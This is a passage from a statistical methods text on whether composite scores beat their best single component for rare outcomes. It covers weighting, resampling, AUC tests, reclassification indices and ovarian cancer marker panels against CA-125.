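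Wainer offered a proof that equal weights lose little even against the true best ones. Suppose k predictors are uncorrelated and standardized, and their true weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75. By his calculation, giving each a weight of 0.5 loses less than k/96 of the outcome's variance. Connolly reports that Laughlin later showed that this figure was too low by a factor of two. The average squared error of a weight spread evenly over a range of 0.5 is 0.5²/12, or 1/48, so the expected loss is k/48. With three predictors, that is 6% of the variance instead of 3%.

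A 6% loss matters more when the predictors explain little of the variance. Wainer extends the theorem to any range of weights 0.5 wide. If the weights lie between 0 and 0.5, three uncorrelated predictors explain only 25% of the variance on average, so the 6% lost by using equal weights is a quarter of what they explain.

Correlation strengthens Dawes's case, because it makes different weightings agree more closely. Dawes notes that X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate at 0.80 when X and Y are uncorrelated. If X and Y correlate at 0.5, the two sums correlate at 0.93. *In Top-Down Decisions, Weighting Variables does Not Matter* (1998) reaches the same conclusion for ranking people, citing Wilks's theorem that almost all weightings of a set of variables agree closely under common conditions.

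But a single component is also a weighting, with every other weight set to zero. When five components all correlate with one another at 0.8, each correlates at 0.92 with their sum. Conditions that make the weights unimportant therefore also tend to make the choice between the composite and a single component matter less. Neither Dawes nor Wainer shows that a sum will beat its best component.

### Why few events make fitted weights unstable

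When the outcome is rare, nearly all the uncertainty comes from the small number of events. A separation estimated from n events has a standard error of about 1/√n, which is 0.10 with 100 events and 0.22 with 20. This error carries over into the weights, and correlation between the components makes it larger.

Regression has to estimate separate weights for components that rise and fall together. If two components correlate at 0.8, it estimates the sum of their weights three times as precisely as the difference. If they correlate perfectly, the split between their weights is arbitrary. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University explain that one can then give either component any weight and adjust the other's without changing any prediction.

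In the invented case, the best weight for fatigue is a quarter of the weight for weight loss. With 20 events, regression would give fatigue a negative weight in about 24% of samples. The best weight for both night sweats and pulse is zero, but regression would always give each a nonzero weight, which would be negative half the time.

Unstable weights do not necessarily harm the ranking, because it hardly matters which of two near-duplicate components carries the weight. But correlation reduces the possible gain from combining components without reducing the error from estimating five weights. A fitted score can also rank patients less well at another hospital if fatigue and weight loss occur together less often there, because a poor division of weight between them then matters more.

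Penalized regression reduces overfitting by penalizing large weights. Ridge regression shrinks all the weights toward zero, and LASSO sets some to exactly zero. *Robust priors for regularized regression* (2020) extends this approach by using equal weighting as a prior, a starting assumption from which the data can move the weights.

Rousson, Trächsel and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the cost of simplicity in score building*, compared fitted and simple scores for predicting a diagnosis of alcohol use disorder in 233 young Swiss men from 20 yes/no questions. The disorder was present in 78 men, or about four events per question, far fewer than the traditional rule of thumb of ten, which other researchers have since questioned. They estimated the weights in four ways, then replaced each set with a count of the questions that had received a positive weight.

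*Optimism* is the amount by which a score looks better on the data used to build it than on new data. To measure it, they drew 500 bootstrap resamples, each the same size as the original group of men and drawn from it with replacement. They rebuilt each score on every resample, measured how much its AUC dropped on the original data, and subtracted the average drop from the score's original AUC.

| Method | Fitted weights, observed | Fitted weights, corrected | Sum score, observed | Sum score, corrected |
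|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.890 | 0.838 | 0.864 | 0.848 |
| Backward selection | 0.876 | 0.828 | 0.866 | 0.835 |
| LASSO | 0.887 | 0.848 | 0.870 | 0.849 |
| Ridge | 0.881 | 0.846 | 0.862 | 0.850 |

The fitted weights always outperformed the sum scores before correction for optimism. After correction, the sum scores were level or slightly ahead, at 0.835 to 0.850 against 0.828 to 0.848. Ordinary regression had an optimism of 0.052, compared with 0.016 for its sum score. Backward selection, which repeatedly drops the least significant question, did worst. Rousson and colleagues add that the confidence intervals would largely overlap, so neither method was clearly better.

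The data suited sum scores unusually well. Eleven of the questions cover the eleven official criteria for the disorder, and the interviewer's diagnosis is a count of those criteria, with two or more required for a diagnosis. The sum scores also involved some fitting, because the regressions had chosen which questions to count. A third of the men had the disorder, so the outcome was far from rare.

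Both kinds of composite easily beat the best single question, which had an AUC of 0.695. But a yes/no question can only sort people into two groups, and adding up 13 of them creates a finer scale as well as combining their information. A single component with several levels would have been harder to beat.

### The case for one good cue

Gigerenzer and Goldstein proposed an even simpler rule than adding. "Take-the-best" compares two options on the most predictive cue and chooses the one that does better. If they tie, it moves to the next cue, and if every cue ties, it guesses. Hogarth and Karelaia (2004) report in *Ignoring information in binary choice with continuous variables* that, across 20 datasets with yes/no cues, take-the-best chose correctly on new data 71% of the time, against 69% for equal weights and 68% for regression. With the cues' exact values, take-the-best and regression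 both reached 76%. Ties are rare with exact values, so take-the-best was relying almost entirely on one cue. The improvement with exact values is also a reason not to reduce a rival component to yes or no while the composite keeps its full scale.

Hogarth and Karelaia worked out when a single cue should predict better than a composite. To beat equal weights, the cue must be clearly more predictive than the others, and the cues must be correlated. This condition is the break-even formula in different notation. The cue also beats regression if there are few observations per predictor as well.

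They checked this by simulation, estimating the weights from 10 observations and testing all three methods on 10 more. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each method picked the higher outcome, a measure much like the AUC. Each range covers five settings and mostly runs from cues of similar quality to cues of very different quality.

| Cues | Average correlation | Single cue | Equal weights | Regression |
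|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 62–79% | 64–74% | 62–80% |
| 3 | about 0.5 | 64–80% | 62–67% | 63–79% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 62–72% | 66–82% | 62–84% |
| 5 | 0.6 | 60–80% | 60–68% | 59–78% |

The single cue was the best method or tied for best in nine of the ten settings with correlations of about 0.5 or 0.6. Equal weights beat the single cue in all five settings with five nearly uncorrelated cues.

The simulation probably favored the single cue, because Hogarth and Karelaia seem to have chosen it in advance. If they had picked the best cue from each sample of 10 observations, its accuracy should have dropped between the fitting data and the new data, but it barely changed, even when all five cues were equally good. Researchers studying a new disease may not be able to choose the cue in advance.

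More data favor regression, as in Dawes's comparison. *Probabilistic Formulation of the Take The Best Heuristic* (2019) tested a version of take-the-best against logistic regression on four datasets. Take-the-best did better on three of them. The fourth had by far the most cases to learn from, and there logistic regression did better at every sample size except the smallest.

Dawes, who advocated adding predictors together, also mentions a case where a single predictor did better. In Libby's bankruptcy data, the ratio of assets to liabilities classified 48 of the 60 firms correctly (80%), compared with about 78% for linear models. The difference is one firm, and it counts only if someone chose that ratio before seeing which firms failed.

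### The best component is flattered too

Picking the best of several components is a form of fitting. The component that performs best in a sample does so partly because it predicts well and partly because of chance in that sample, and the advantage due to chance doesn't carry over to new people.

Suppose all five signs were equally good, with a true AUC of 0.69 each, and a study had 25 events. The sign that did best in that study would have an AUC of about 0.73 on average. The plain sum isn't picked for its result, so its AUC would average its true value of 0.74. The composite's real lead of 0.05 would therefore look like a lead of about 0.01. This bias grows with the number of components and shrinks a little when they are correlated, because chance then tends to push their AUCs in the same direction.

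In the original version of the invented case, weight loss really is the best sign. The next table gives approximate AUCs for four ways of choosing a score, assuming there are enough non-events that they add no uncertainty.

| Score | Same data, 20 events | New data, after 20 events | New data, after 50 events | New data, after 100 events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight loss, named in advance | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.760 | 0.760 |
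| Whichever sign looks best | 0.765 | 0.746 | 0.758 | 0.760 |
| Plain sum | 0.744 | 0.744 | 0.744 | 0.744 |
| Fitted weights | 0.789 | 0.749 | 0.761 | 0.765 |

With 20 events, the sign that performs best in the data is the wrong one about 18% of the time. The fitted composite has about twice as much optimism as the picked sign (0.040 against 0.019) because it has more to estimate. On the data used to fit the composite and pick the sign, the composite would lead by 0.024, but its real lead is 0.003. Weight loss would beat both if somebody had chosen it before seeing the data.

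The fitted weights need about 50 events to perform as well as weight loss alone. With fewer than about 17 events, they perform worse than even the plain sum.

Ideally, researchers should name the component to beat in advance, based on earlier studies or current practice. The comparison then needs no correction for selection, and the named component is usually the score that the composite would replace. If nobody can name one, the researchers should choose it by a fixed rule, such as the highest AUC in the development data, and validate that selection step along with the rest of the analysis.

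The more candidate scores a search covers, the more the winner's observed AUC overstates its true performance. The group that first collected the Swiss alcohol data tried all 1,048,575 possible sums of the 20 questions. The sum with the highest observed AUC scored 0.872, but after correction it fell to 0.841, below the 0.849 of the sum that LASSO chose.

### Nested resampling

One held-out sample gives a fair test, but with a rare outcome it wastes events that the researchers need for building. Resampling lets every event serve both purposes in turn, provided that each round repeats the whole process, including the weighting and the picking. A workable version goes like this:

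1. Divide the cases at random into five parts, with the events spread evenly among them.
2. Set one part aside. Using only the other four, calculate the averages and standard deviations for standardizing and settle any directions that are still open.
3. Within those four parts, fit the weights. If the rule has a setting to tune, such as the size of a penalty, tune it by a second round of splitting inside these four parts. This inner round is what makes the procedure nested.
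4. On the same four parts, pick the best single component by the fixed rule, and set the cutoffs for both scores.
5. Freeze both scores, apply them to the part set aside, and record the difference in AUC or in events caught.
6. Repeat until each part has had its turn, then repeat the whole procedure with new random divisions and average the differences.

The AUCs should be calculated within each part of the data, because scores with different weights are not on the same scale and shouldn't be pooled. It also helps to count how often each component is picked as the best. If weight loss is picked in 95% of the rounds, it is clearly the component to beat. If the pick varies among three signs, the data can't identify the best one, and the result describes the procedure of picking a sign from a sample of that size rather than any particular sign.

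A common shortcut is to select components on the full dataset and then cross-validate only the weights. Because the held-out cases have already influenced the selection, the composite's estimated performance remains partly inflated. The same applies to the best single component if it is chosen on the full dataset.

Etzioni and colleagues followed most of this procedure. They randomly split their data into two-thirds for building and one-third for testing, used cross-validation within the larger part to limit the complexity of the rules, and repeated everything with 25 different splits. They compared the combined rules with total PSA, which doctors already used, so they did not have to choose a component. They restricted total PSA to a set of cutoffs about as coarse as those of the combined rules. In a typical split, the combination had an AUC of 0.749 and total PSA had 0.747. The improvement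 was not statistically significant, even with 429 cancers, and it looks much smaller than the drop in false positives from 8.8% to 5.9% that one rule had shown on the full data. This may be partly because the AUC averages over all cutoffs, while that rule uses a strict one.

With 100 events, five-fold cross-validation leaves 80 for building and 20 for testing in each round. With fewer events, the bootstrap that Rousson and colleagues used makes better use of the data, because every resample is as large as the original dataset. Researchers then have to estimate optimism in the same way for the composite and the picked component, and subtract each estimate from the corresponding performance figure. With ten events, each test fold would contain only two, and no form of resampling can supply the missing information. At that size, the defensible comparison is between a plain sum and a single component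 that were both fixed before anyone saw the outcomes.

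## Testing the difference when events are few

Once the composite and the single component are fixed, the next step is to test whether the difference between their AUCs is larger than chance would produce. A rare outcome makes this harder because there are few events, but it does not change what the AUC means or raise or lower it.

### Precision depends on the events

An AUC is an average with one value for each person who falls ill, namely the share of well people who have a lower score. With m events and n non-events, and scores that follow bell curves with the same spread, its variance is

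V/m + V/n

where V is about 0.067 at an AUC of 0.70 and 0.056 at an AUC of 0.76. In the invented rare-disease case, m is 100 and n is 99,900, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from the events. The AUC of 0.76 for weight loss has a standard error of 0.024, which gives a 95% confidence interval from about 0.71 to 0.81. Another million well people would hardly narrow it. Discarding all but 100 of the well people would only raise the standard error to 0.033.

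Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025) checked this by simulation in *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*. They started from the records of 3.1 million people who had made mental health visits, with 149 predictors per person. The event was self-harm within 90 days. They generated outcomes at rates of 0.46%, 0.92% and 1.84%, and drew training sets of 5,000 to 1 million visits. For each combination, they created 2,500 datasets, fitted three kinds of model, and compared each model's cross-validated AUC with its AUC in 1.6 million fresh records.

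In simulations by Minus and colleagues, the error in the AUC depended on the number of events, not the event rate. With about 1,837 events, the bias was effectively zero, and 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. The next smaller size they simulated had about 920 events, so 1,837 is not a sharp threshold. They also didn't vary how strongly the predictors were related to the outcome, and stronger predictors might need fewer events.

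A score's AUC can be estimated accurately even when the score is poor. With 23 events and 149 predictors, ordinary logistic regression had a true AUC of 0.53, barely better than guessing, while ridge regression reached 0.82. With about 4,600 events, ordinary regression did slightly better than ridge, with an AUC of 0.86 compared with 0.85.

Positive predictive value, unlike AUC, depends by definition on the event rate. In the datasets Minus and colleagues used to build their simulation, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.87 at both the lowest and the highest event rate, and flagging the riskiest 5% of visits caught about half of the events at both. But the positive predictive value was 4.7% at the lowest rate and 18.1% at the highest. If one paper reports a higher predictive value for a composite than another reports for a single marker, the reason may only be that the disease was more common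 in the first paper's population.

### Comparing two AUCs on the same people

The standard test for comparing two AUCs measured on the same people is DeLong's (1988). Suppose a person who later becomes ill scores higher on weight loss than 90% of those who stay well, and higher on the sum of the five signs than 80% of them. That person contributes a difference of 10 percentage points in favor of weight loss. The average of these differences over all the events is the difference in AUC, and their spread measures the uncertainty in that average. The test repeats the calculation for the non-events, adds the two variances, and divides the difference in AUC by the resulting standard error. A ratio above 1.96 or below -1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

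When non-events are plentiful, testing the difference between the composite and its best component is close to a paired t-test with one number per event. With 20 events among 100,000 people, the test effectively compares 20 numbers.

Testing both scores on the same people makes the estimated difference between their AUCs much more precise. If a sample happens to include patients with unusually obvious disease, both AUCs rise and the difference between them barely changes. *powerROC* (2025), which describes a web tool for planning such studies, notes that the two estimates are usually positively correlated. The stronger the correlation, the fewer events a study needs.

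The required number of events is approximately

m = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2V(1 − ρ)/δ²

where δ is the difference in AUC, ρ is the correlation between the two AUC estimates, 1.96 is the cutoff for significance and 0.84 is the allowance for 80% power (an 80% chance of a significant result if the difference is real). The formula assumes that non-events are so numerous that they add no uncertainty.

Suppose researchers want to detect an AUC of 0.71 against 0.70, and the estimates correlate at 0.9. The squared bracket is 7.84. V averages 0.066 over the two AUCs, so 2V(1 − ρ) is 0.0132, and δ² is 0.0001. The study would therefore need about 1,040 events, or just over a million people at a base rate of 1 in 1,000.

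It is easy to use the wrong value for V. Hanley and McNeil's widely used 1982 shortcut assumes skewed scores, so it has separate values for events and non-events, here 0.086 and 0.0485. With the value for events, the study requires 1,350 events. Using the value for non-events by mistake would give 760 events, or 760,000 people, and the study would be too small.

The next table applies the formula to other cases, all with 80% power.

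| AUCs compared | Events needed at ρ = 0.5 | At ρ = 0.75 | At ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 and 0.71 | 5,200 | 2,600 | 1,040 |
| 0.70 and 0.72 | 1,280 | 640 | 260 |
| 0.70 and 0.75 | 200 | 100 | 40 |

In the invented case, weight loss has an AUC of 0.760 and the plain sum has 0.744. The two estimates would correlate at about 0.75, so showing that weight loss is better would take about 920 events. With the health service's 100 events, the test would detect the difference only 15% of the time, and the sum would have the higher observed AUC in about 18% of samples.

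### When the composite contains the component

DeLong's test works for two scores that were fixed before anyone looked at the test data. But many researchers fit one regression with the single component and another with that component plus several more, calculate both AUCs on the data they used for fitting, and use DeLong's test to compare them. The two models are nested, because the smaller one is the larger one with some weights set to zero.

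Seshan, Gonen and Begg (2011), in *Comparing ROC Curves Derived From Regression Models*, give two reasons why the test fails here. First, it treats patients as independent, but their fitted scores all depend on the same estimated weights and so vary together from sample to sample. Second, the regression chooses the sign of each weight. A worthless added marker will look harmful by chance in half of all samples, but the regression then gives it a negative weight, which turns the apparent harm into an apparent gain. The test assumes that a worthless marker will lower the AUC half of the time, but this rarely happens.

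In one simulation by Seshan and colleagues, the added marker was worthless, so DeLong's test statistic should have had an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Its average was 0.35 and its variance 0.23. The test usually declared a worthless marker significant in about 1 of 5,000 samples, when a 5% test should do so in 250. Because the test is so conservative, it also misses real improvements. When Seshan and colleagues added a marker with a separation of 0.3 to an equally good one, in 500 people of whom about half had the event, a standard test of the marker's regression weight detected it in 91% of samples and DeLong's test in 39%.

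Demler, Pencina and D'Agostino (2012), in *Misuse of DeLong test to compare AUCs for nested models*, traced the failure to the same situation, in which the added predictor has no association with the outcome. The difference in AUC then does not follow the bell curve that the test requires. They recommend testing the association first and estimating the change in AUC only if the association is significant, with a confidence interval that may come from DeLong's method.

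*One statistical test is sufficient for assessing new predictive markers* also recommends a single test of the regression model, because requiring a significant AUC test as well only makes real gains harder to find. A recent paper, *Limited Incremental Value of Six Haemogram-Derived Inflammatory Indices for Detecting Endometrial Carcinoma*, followed this advice by using a likelihood-ratio test for each index and reporting the change in AUC only descriptively. None of the six tests was significant. The paper warns that its intervals for the change in AUC are approximate, since Demler and colleagues did not evaluate how well such intervals perform for predictors that add nothing.

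For the five warning signs, a likelihood-ratio test would work like this:

1. Fit a logistic regression with weight loss alone.
2. Fit another with all five signs.
3. Double the improvement in log-likelihood, a measure of how well a model fits the data.
4. Compare the result with a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom, one for each added sign.

The comparison in step 4 is a large-sample approximation, which becomes unreliable with few events. Seshan and colleagues describe a permutation test that avoids the usual reference distribution. It splits the new marker into the part that the old one predicts and a remainder, shuffles the remainder among the patients, refits both models and records the difference in AUC. Repeating this many times shows what differences to expect by chance. In their simulations, the test had about the same power as the standard test of the weight,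 so they saw no particular advantage in it. But their samples had 250 or 500 people, about half of whom had the event, so the simulations did not test how it performs when events are few.

A significant likelihood-ratio test shows that the other components contain information that the single component lacks, but not that a particular composite uses that information well. In the invented case, the test would be significant with enough events because fatigue and poor appetite add a little predictive information to weight loss, yet the plain sum predicts worse than weight loss alone. DeLong's test is appropriate for comparing the plain sum with a component named in advance, since neither score has fitted weights.

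The test's validity on held-out data is more contentious. Seshan and colleagues argue that the test remains invalid there. If the extra marker adds nothing, a composite with fitted weights is the old marker plus some noise, so its true AUC is slightly lower than the old marker's rather than equal to it. *On the assessment of the added value of new predictive biomarkers* maintains that the test is valid for any two models, nested or not, if they are frozen and then tested on independent data.

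Both positions can be right because they concern different hypotheses. Seshan and colleagues ask whether the marker adds any information. A hospital choosing between two finished scores needs to know which one ranks patients better, and a composite that noise has made worse should lose that comparison. DeLong's test on held-out data is the right test for the hospital's comparison.

Cross-validation does not provide held-out data of this kind, because every case helps to train the models that are tested on the other cases. The preprint *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of models built to be equally good. DeLong's test on predictions from one round of ten-fold cross-validation found a significant difference 21% of the time instead of 5%. With 30 rounds, that rose to 77%, because the test counted the same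 patients again in each round. Testing on cross-validated predictions therefore produces too many significant results, unlike testing on the fitting data, which produces too few.

The nested resampling described earlier therefore gives a fair estimate of the difference but no valid p-value from DeLong's test. Zeng and colleagues propose repeatedly splitting the data into halves and running the comparison in each half. Each split gives a pair of independent results, which makes it possible to estimate how much results from overlapping data vary together. This method had the best overall balance of error control and power among the 13 tests they compared. Its drawback for a rare outcome is that a study with 100 events has only 50 in each half.

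### From a gain in accuracy to people

If Bansal and Pepe's two uncorrelated markers were used to screen 100,000 people for a disease that affects 1 in 2,000, there would be 50 events and 99,950 non-events. At a 5% false-positive rate, either score would produce 4,998 false alarms.

| | One marker | Both markers |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| Sensitivity | 18.3% | 27.6% |
| Events found, of 50 | 9 | 14 |
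| False alarms | 4,998 | 4,998 |
| Flagged people per event found | about 550 | about 360 |

The composite finds about five more of the 50 events than the single marker does, an increase of about half. It still misses 36, and more than 99.7% of the people it flags are well. Finding each additional event requires about 21,500 tests for the second marker.

The service could instead use the improvement to reduce false alarms. If it raised the composite's cutoff until it found only nine events, as many as one marker finds alone, the false-positive rate would fall to about 2.5%, and about 2,450 fewer people would have a false alarm. For a rare disease, this may be the more valuable use of a better score.

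A study of these 100,000 people would probably not prove that the composite is better at this cutoff. The relevant test for comparing the two sensitivities is McNemar's, which uses only the events that one score catches and the other misses. Suppose both scores catch six events, the composite alone catches eight, and the single marker alone catches three. If the scores were equally good, each of the 11 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would occur 23% of the time. *Evaluation metrics and statistical tests for machine learning* recommends this exact binomial calculation when there are fewer than 20 disagreements, and a chi-squared approximation when there are more.

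A study would need about 175 events to detect this difference in sensitivity with 80% power, but only about 60 to detect the corresponding difference in AUC, because the AUC uses every patient's rank rather than just which patients score above a cutoff. Testing the AUC instead is useful only if the score with the higher AUC is also better at the cutoff the service will use, and the earlier example of markers correlated among healthy people showed that it may not be.

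### Which measure for which question

| Measure | Question | Affected by the base rate? |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | How well does the score rank events above non-events, over all cutoffs? | No |
| Sensitivity at a fixed false-positive rate | What share of events does the score catch for a tolerable share of false alarms? | No |
| Precision-recall curve | What share of flagged people have the event, as the cutoff loosens to catch more events? | Yes |
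| Calibration | Do the stated risks match how often the event occurs? | Yes |
| Net benefit | Does acting on the score do more good than harm, given the cost of a false alarm? | Yes |

Van Calster and colleagues recommend that a study always report the AUC, a calibration plot, a measure of clinical utility such as net benefit, and a plot of the predicted risks in people with and without the event. They object to judging a score only over an acceptable range of sensitivity or false-positive rate. A requirement such as "at least 90% sensitivity" can imply very different risk cutoffs in different populations, so it isn't based on how harmful each kind of error actually is.

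Van Calster and colleagues are right about choosing a cutoff, but their objection is weaker when two scores are compared on the same people at the same false-positive rate. Both scores then produce the same number of false alarms, so the one that detects more events is better at that rate.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which events occur. A sum of grades from 0 to 500 can't be checked for calibration until somebody converts the totals into probabilities. The simplest check is to divide the number of events that occurred by the number predicted. With 100 events, even perfectly calibrated risks would often give a ratio anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2. Calibration matters when a doctor acts on a predicted risk, such as 10%. But poor calibration is no reason to prefer the component, since researchers can usually correct the predicted risks without changing how the composite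 ranks people.

Net benefit is the number of events found minus a weighted count of false alarms, all divided by the number of people. The weight is the harm of a false alarm relative to the benefit of finding an event. Flagging nobody has a net benefit of zero.

In the screening example, suppose doctors would accept up to 999 false alarms to find one event. The 4,998 false alarms then cancel out the benefit of finding five events. Per 100,000 people, the single marker has a net benefit of about 4 events and the composite about 9. If doctors would accept only 499 false alarms per event, the false alarms cancel out ten events, so the single marker does slightly more harm than good (−1) while the composite is still worthwhile (4). At 199 false alarms per event, the net benefit is −16 for the single marker and −11 for the composite, and the service should use neither score at this cutoff. A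 decision curve plots net benefit over a range of acceptable false alarms per event, with the cutoff adjusted to each one. None of these figures includes the cost of measuring the second marker.

### The dispute over precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots positive predictive value, which machine-learning researchers call precision, against sensitivity, which they call recall. Many researchers prefer the area under this curve (AUPRC) to the AUC for rare events. *As easy as APC* (2021) warns that ROC curves can look far too optimistic when one outcome is much rarer than the other. *Graph Neural Networks in Multi-Omics Cancer Research* (2025) recommends the AUPRC because it leaves out true negatives, the well people whom a score correctly does not flag. When 99.9% of people are well, a false-positive rate of 5% sounds small, but if sensitivity is low it can mean hundreds of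 false alarms for each event found, which a precision-recall curve shows as low precision.

Van Calster and colleagues reply that the AUPRC is lower than the AUC because it measures something else, not because the AUC overstates performance. They add that the AUPRC has no clear interpretation, changes with the base rate, and leaves out true negatives, which matter in medicine because these patients are spared an unnecessary procedure.

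McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, worked out exactly how the two areas differ. Both use the false-positive rate at a cutoff set at each event's score. The AUC is 1 minus the average of these rates. The AUPRC is also 1 minus an average, but each rate is first divided by the share of all people above its cutoff, and the average is multiplied by the share of non-events. Because few people are above a high cutoff, the division gives more weight to errors near the top of the ranking. When a non-event ranks just above an event, swapping the two improves the AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but improves the AUPRC more near the top.

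McDermott and colleagues therefore argue that the choice between the AUPRC and the AUC should depend on where in the ranking errors matter, not on how rare the event is. They favor the AUPRC for choosing a few candidate molecules for expensive laboratory tests, where only the top of the list counts. They favor the AUC for early cancer screening, where the serious error is ranking a patient with cancer too low.

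They also found that optimizing the AUPRC can be unfair to the group with fewer events. In a simulation with two groups, with event rates of 5% and 1%, they repeatedly made whichever small change to the scores most improved the AUPRC. The AUC rose in the group with more events and, in the more realistic version of the procedure, fell in the group with fewer. When they chose changes by the AUC instead, both groups improved. Results on four real datasets were mixed where the groups had similar event rates, and clearer where the rates differed more.

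McDermott and colleagues found 424 papers claiming that the AUPRC is better for rare events. Of these, 167 cited no source, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. This shows that researchers repeated the claim carelessly, but the theorem is the better argument against it.

When a composite and a component are tested on the same people, the choice between ROC area and precision-recall area matters less. At any given sensitivity, the score with fewer false positives also has the higher precision. A score whose ROC curve is higher everywhere therefore has the higher precision-recall curve everywhere too, so the two areas can rank the scores differently only if the curves cross.

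The ROC curves cross in the earlier example of two markers that correlate at 0.8 among non-events only, where the sum has the higher AUC but catches fewer events at a 5% false-positive rate. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the AUPRC is about 0.0021 for the sum and 0.0027 for the single marker, so it correctly favors the marker that works better at a strict cutoff. But these values are hard to interpret (random guessing would give 0.001), and comparing the sensitivities leads to the same choice in terms that a health service can use.

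### Reclassification indices

Papers on new markers often report the net reclassification index, or NRI, which Pencina and colleagues proposed in 2008. The categorical version sorts people into risk groups, such as low, medium and high, once with the old model and once with the new one. It takes the share of people with events who moved up minus the share who moved down, and adds the share of people without events who moved down minus the share who moved up. The continuous version has no groups and counts any change in predicted risk, however small.

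The continuous NRI looks impressive because it counts even tiny changes in predicted risk. In the earlier example of two equally good markers that correlate at 0.8, adding the second raises the AUC only from 0.70 to 0.71. But it raises the predicted risk for 55% of events and 45% of non-events, which gives a continuous NRI of 0.20. A reader could easily mistake that for a 20% improvement.

The categorical version has a different weakness when events are rare. It adds the shares of events and non-events with equal weight. At a base rate of 1 in 2,000, one percentage point of the events in a population of 100,000 is half a person, while one percentage point of the non-events is about 1,000 people. With two risk groups, detecting one more event therefore counts as much as avoiding 1,999 false alarms, regardless of how doctors or patients would weigh them. Calculating net benefit requires someone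 to choose this weight explicitly.

Significance tests for the NRI are also doubtful. *A confidence ellipse for the Net Reclassification Improvement* reports that values below 0.01 can be statistically significant, and cites Pepe and colleagues' view that the index has no valid methods of inference. Kerr (2023) writes in course slides on evaluating biomarkers that a lot of reclassification does not imply better performance.

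The underlying table can still be informative. *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers* describes it as most useful when the risk groups were defined in advance and affect treatment. It recommends comparing predicted with observed risk among the people who changed groups, to see whether the moves were correct. With a rare outcome, some of the table's cells for these people may contain no events.

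*Monocyte Distribution Width and Composite Biomarker Assessment for Prognostic Stratification of Sepsis* (Arsenijević, Stanojević Pirković and colleagues, 2026) shows how far the two versions can differ. Of the 60 intensive-care patients it followed with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, 24 died. Death was common in this group, but 24 events is very few. The researchers gave patients one point for each of four blood markers that was high, and added this composite to SOFA, an established score for organ failure.

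The continuous NRI was 1.16 on a scale from −2 to 2, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.68 to 1.64. If deaths and survivals contributed equally, the predicted risk moved in the right direction for 79% of patients. The categorical NRI was −0.04, so these changes produced no net improvement in patients' assignment to risk groups.

Arsenijević and colleagues also used DeLong's test to compare the combined model (AUC 0.89) with SOFA alone (AUC 0.81), and the p-value was 0.025. The combined model contains SOFA, so the models are nested. DeLong's test is too conservative for nested models, but that flaw cannot explain a significant result. They chose the cutoffs for the four markers using the same 60 patients, which is a likelier source of exaggeration. Elsewhere in the paper, SOFA alone has an AUC of 0.839, which would reduce the gain from 0.08 to 0.05. They describe their findings as hypothesis-generating,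 and the interval for the categorical NRI, from −0.33 to 0.26, includes both a substantial deterioration and a substantial improvement.

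## Blood-marker panels against CA-125 for ovarian cancer

Composites have had their fullest clinical test in ovarian cancer. The disease is rare, doctors have had one established blood marker for it, CA-125, since the 1980s, and many research groups have tried to beat that marker with a panel, a composite of several substances measured in the same blood sample.

CA-125 is a protein that most ovarian tumors release into the blood. Early detection would be valuable. Terry, Schock and colleagues (2016) report in *A Prospective Evaluation of Early Detection Biomarkers for Ovarian Cancer* that five-year survival is more than 90% when doctors find the cancer while it is still local, but less than 30% when they find it late, as they do in about 60% of cases. But around 20% of ovarian cancers produce little or no CA-125, and pregnancy and benign conditions can also raise it. A second marker could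 therefore help, especially one that is high when CA-125 is low, which is the kind Pinsky and Zhu's theorem favors.

Screening healthy women requires a very accurate test. O'Shannessy, Somers and colleagues (2013), in *Serum folate receptor alpha, mesothelin and megakaryocyte potentiating factor in ovarian cancer*, give the usual target as a sensitivity above 75% and a false-positive rate below 0.4%, which should mean no more than ten operations for each cancer found. But about 1 woman in 2,500 develops the disease each year, and at that base rate these limits give about 14 operations per cancer found.

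### Blood taken at diagnosis

Most panels start with blood from women who already have symptoms or a diagnosis, which is the easiest to get, and the results often favor the panel. The review *Current and Emerging Methods for Ovarian Cancer Screening and Diagnostics* considered only blood tests with some form of validation and found that most had beaten CA-125. One four-marker panel caught 70% of cancers at a 2% false-positive rate, compared with 40% for CA-125.

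In one of the larger comparisons, *Performance of a multianalyte test as an aid for the diagnosis of ovarian cancer*, Autelitano, Raineri and colleagues (2012) combined CA-125 with four proteins linked to inflammation. They tested the panel on 222 women with ovarian cancer, 53 with borderline tumors, 223 with benign gynecological conditions and 244 healthy women. The panel had an AUC of 0.884 and CA-125 alone had 0.843, a statistically significant difference. At a 5% false-positive rate, the panel detected 69.5% of the tumors and CA-125 alone detected 62.5%.

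With 275 events, this lead is unlikely to be due to chance. The choice of controls is a bigger worry, because the test is meant for women with symptoms but more than half of the controls were healthy. When Autelitano and colleagues compared cancer patients with only the healthy controls, the AUCs rose to 0.949 for the panel and 0.919 for CA-125. Dropping the other controls therefore raised CA-125's AUC by 0.076, nearly twice the panel's original lead.

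The four added proteins also respond to illness in general. One of them, C-reactive protein, had a median level of 1.4 mg/L in healthy women, 4.8 mg/L in women with early-stage cancer and 21.8 mg/L in women with late-stage cancer. So it best distinguishes patients from healthy women when the cancer is advanced, which is when CA-125 alone already works best.

Autelitano and colleagues had picked the five markers in an earlier study, but they fitted the model to the new women and tested it by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each woman's result from a model trained on all the others. This deals with overfitted weights, but it cannot remove any systematic difference between the healthy women's blood samples, which came from a pathology laboratory, and the patients', which came from tissue banks and hospital clinics. The study also reports that CA-125 caught 62.5% of tumors at false-positive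 rates of both 5% and 10%. Loosening the cutoff enough to flag another 23 women without cancer would then have caught no more tumors, which seems unlikely. If the figure at 10% is too low, the panel's apparent 15-point lead at that rate is too large.

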